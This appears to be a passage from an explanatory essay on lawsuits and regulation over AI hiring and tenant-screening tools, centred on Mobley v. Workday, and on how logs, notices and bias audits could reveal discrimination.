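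An employer that builds its own screening agent on a rented chat model falls between these examples. Unlike a spreadsheet, the model evaluates applicants, but the model's developer may not know that anyone is using it to hire, and it is hard to argue that the employer delegated hiring to the developer. A start-up that packages the same model as a recruiting agent and sells it to employers is much more like Workday.

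Mobley lost on other points. Lin rejected the argument that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had found the vacancies himself. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a discriminatory effect is not the same as intending that effect. Mobley may ask to revive those claims if evidence of intent emerges.

The disparate-impact claims survived. One rejection can't show a disparity, but Lin thought that over 100 rejections from many employers that all used Workday made one plausible. Those rejections would be much weaker as proof. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, gives the plaintiffs' figures for Workday's recruiting platform in 2024, which were more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications.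 Someone with that chance on each of 100 independent applications would have about a 1 in 2,650 chance of getting no offers. If the chance were only 2% each time, the probability of getting none would be 13%. On a platform this large, many people would have long runs of rejections even without discrimination.

A judge at this stage assumes that plausible allegations are true. Lin therefore made no finding that Workday's tools are biased, or even that they rejected Mobley.

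### The age-discrimination collective

In February 2025 Mobley asked to turn the age claim into a collective action, a group lawsuit that people have to opt into. Four other applicants over 40 gave similar accounts in support, describing hundreds of applications with almost no success. Lin granted the request that May in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). The collective covers people aged 40 and over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and whom its AI did not recommend.

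Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) describes the test Mobley had to meet as a "low bar". He needed substantial allegations of a common policy, and the only direct consequence of meeting the test was that potential members would receive notice of the case.

Workday objected that it doesn't recommend anyone, so the collective had no members. Lin pointed to Candidate Skills Match, which compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An applicant marked "low" could count as someone Workday had declined to recommend, even if a person sent the rejection. Lin left the parties to work out which applicants would count.

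Members don't have to show that they were qualified for the job or would have got it. They allege that they had to compete on unequal terms. That injury is enough to seek an order changing the system, though qualifications may still affect who can claim damages. Workday told the court that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications using its software in the relevant period, and more than 15,000 people have joined the case.

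Two later rulings let the age claim proceed. In March 2026, Lin again held that the federal age discrimination statute protects job applicants, HR Dive reported. The appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta disagree with her on this point. In July, she refused to let Workday appeal that question to the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, before the case ends (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

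### California reaches beyond its borders

By then three more named plaintiffs had joined Mobley and added claims of sex, race and age discrimination under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act. Workday argued that the Act doesn't protect people outside California who apply for jobs outside California. Lin disagreed on 22 June 2026. According to HR Dive, Workday did not dispute that it designed, trained and ran the tools from its California headquarters, so the alleged wrong happened in California wherever the applicant lived.

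Lin also rejected the argument that Workday could be liable only if its customers were. As Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, she relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 decision in which the state's supreme court held an employer's business agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. This could matter a lot because so many companies in the sector are Californian. For example, an applicant in Texas, where the AI law requires intent to discriminate, might be able to use California's law against a vendor in San Francisco.

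The same ruling let one plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, argue that the software inferred ill health from medical leave and patterns of treatment and recovery. Lin threw out another plaintiff's claim of bias against Asian Americans, but only because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

California's Civil Rights Council had already written similar rules, which have been in force since October 2025. They apply the state's employment law to any computer process that makes or assists a hiring decision, and they count a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. They also treat anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, as relevant evidence, along with the quality and date of the tests and what the employer did about the results.

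### The motion to break up the collective

On 14 September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Class members are generally included without opting in, so certification would greatly enlarge the case. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked her to dissolve the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

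Workday argues that there is no common policy to try, because the case concerns three features that two companies built and trained on different data, and each customer decides whether to turn them on and how to configure them. It also says that for most of the 15,000 people who joined, there is no evidence that its AI scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the available data doesn't include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

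Workday points out that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of the AI features and nearly 500 that hadn't. If the AI were responsible, one might expect worse outcomes at the employers that had enabled it. But the people who joined the case did so because employers kept rejecting them, so their accounts would show rejection almost everywhere. A useful comparison would need the success rates of older and younger applicants at both kinds of employer.

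These are one side's arguments. Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the collective, its members could still sue separately, but few would, because a claim over one lost job may not cover the cost of statistical experts.

### Tenant scores and consumer reports

Vendors of tenant-screening tools have similarly argued that the landlord makes the decision. That argument failed at an early stage for SafeRent, whose score led to Mary Louis's rejection. In July 2023 a federal judge in Massachusetts let her Fair Housing Act claim against SafeRent go ahead even though the company wasn't the landlord. The settlement, which won final approval in November 2024, restricts for five years what SafeRent can show landlords. The company can't score an applicant with a housing voucher unless an independent body has validated the score.

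The argument succeeded in Mikhail Arroyo's case over the dismissed theft charge. After a trial in 2023, a federal judge in Connecticut held that the screening company was not liable under the Fair Housing Act, because the landlord had chosen the filter's settings and made the decision. The two cases are hard to compare, since one settled before trial. But they suggest that a vendor is less likely to be held liable when the landlord sets the criteria, and more likely when the vendor's own formula weighs the applicant. Lin drew a similar line between Workday and a spreadsheet. The vendor of an agent built on a language model will often be in the second position, because the agent has to interpret vague instructions such as "find reliable tenants".

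The judge in the Arroyo case did find that the screening company had broken consumer-reporting law by making it too hard for Arroyo's mother to see his file. In *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, the plaintiffs are trying to apply that kind of law to hiring. Eightfold sells software that scores applicants for employers. According to Mills, the plaintiffs allege that it builds profiles and scores without adequate disclosure. They argue that these profiles and scores are consumer reports, like a credit report or a background check.

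If they are right, the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act gives applicants several rights:

1. The employer must tell them that it will get a report, and obtain their written permission.
2. Before rejecting them because of it, the employer must give them a copy and a summary of their rights.
3. They can dispute mistakes, and the company that made the report must investigate.

This theory is attractive because applicants don't have to prove discrimination. An applicant whose score came from the wrong person's employment history has a claim whatever their race or age. The main difficulty is that a company that analyses résumés for an employer may not be a "consumer reporting agency". Eightfold can argue that it only processes what applicants and employers supply, and it denies scraping social media. The theory would be stronger against an agent that searches the web for information about an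 applicant than against one that only reads the application. It probably wouldn't apply to an employer that runs its own agent, since the Act regulates reports that one organisation supplies to another.

### One offer and nothing to compare it with

A seller who gets an opening offer of $7,400 for a $10,000 car can't tell that the same agent offered someone else $8,000. Comparing offers with a few other sellers wouldn't show whether the agent discriminated, because their cars differ too. Suppose an agent's opening offers vary for legitimate reasons, with a standard deviation of $1,500, and one group's offers are $600 lower on average. An investigator would need offers to about 100 sellers from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

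A log can make up for much of this. If it holds the exact messages, the agent's instructions and the model version, an investigator can turn one real offer into a paired audit by rerunning the negotiation with only the name changed. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of $300, 100 runs under each name would measure the gap to within about $83, which is easily enough to detect a $600 difference.

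Investigators may be unable to replay a log accurately because the developer has retired the model or a web page that influenced the agent has changed. Even an accurate replay won't show whether a neutral rule excludes one group more than another. To find that out, investigators need the outcomes of many applicants along with their race, sex or age, which employers often don't record.

The records that do exist can be hard to get. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled in the Workday case that the company could withhold its bias-testing data. Maatman and colleagues explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that the data was privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Workday could say publicly that it tests for bias without losing that protection. According to PYMNTS's summary of an article by the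 law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, Workday had to hand over the historical data underlying its audits, so the plaintiffs' experts may be able to run some tests of their own.

Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data. Each employer owns that data under Workday's standard contract (CDF Labor Law, 2026). A year earlier, Lin had thought Workday could probably get the data because the contracts make an exception for court orders, but Beeler held that this didn't amount to control. By then, the plaintiffs had subpoenaed third parties for the data, and some had told them to ask Workday.

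The ruling on privilege gives companies a reason to run bias tests through their lawyers, as Maatman and colleagues advise. California's rules make a good result worth having, but a company that wants to use one in its defence will probably have to disclose the test. Courts will therefore probably see the favourable tests and not the others. Requiring companies by law to conduct an audit and publish the results avoids this problem.

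Notices would also help establish whether a tool scored an applicant at all. Workday objects that there is no evidence its AI scored most members of the collective, which is hard for them to answer because nobody told them at the time. A line in each rejection naming the tool and stating whether it had scored the application would have settled this. Mills reports that from October 2027 Connecticut will require employers to disclose a tool's name, purpose and categories of data. Separate privacy rules in California, due to apply from January 2027, will let many applicants ask how an automated system reached its result.

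Records also have to last long enough to be useful. California's employment rules require employers to keep data from automated decision systems for four years. The general federal rule for private employers' hiring records is one year, so the evidence about other applicants could be gone by the time an applicant has found a lawyer and filed a claim.

### What New York City's audit law achieved

New York City has required audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023, under Local Law 144. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool within the year before using it, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and race. The law doesn't require an employer to stop using a tool with a bad result. The audits also needn't cover age or disability, so they wouldn't have tested Mobley's age claim.

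Few employers appear to have complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers, and the students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it applies only when a tool largely replaces human judgement or outweighs every other factor, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

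The state comptroller's review of December 2025 found the city's enforcement "ineffective". Mills attributes this mainly to officials misrouting complaints and checking the published audits only superficially. The city surveyed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Penalties are up to $500 for the first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and every day counts separately, so a year of unlawful use could in theory cost $546,500. The city has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

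Even with better enforcement, audits would have a weakness because they can pool data from several employers. Suppose a tool passes 20 of 100 Black applicants and 40 of 100 white ones at one company, and 80 of 100 Black applicants and 60 of 100 white ones at another. Across both companies, the tool passes half of each group, so the audit shows no disparity, although Black applicants at the first company passed at half the white rate. Sellers cites research from Stanford that found a hiring tool can pass an audit in aggregate but still systematically screen people out. Publishing results for each employer would expose the problem, at least where there are enough applicants to measure it.

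None of these rules covers haggling, but an online marketplace whose buyers use agents may already have records of the offers those agents made to thousands of sellers. It could compare the offers by sellers' names or neighbourhoods without waiting for a complaint, then rerun a sample of the negotiations with the names changed to see whether the offers change. The same records could also clear a user whose agent had treated everyone alike.
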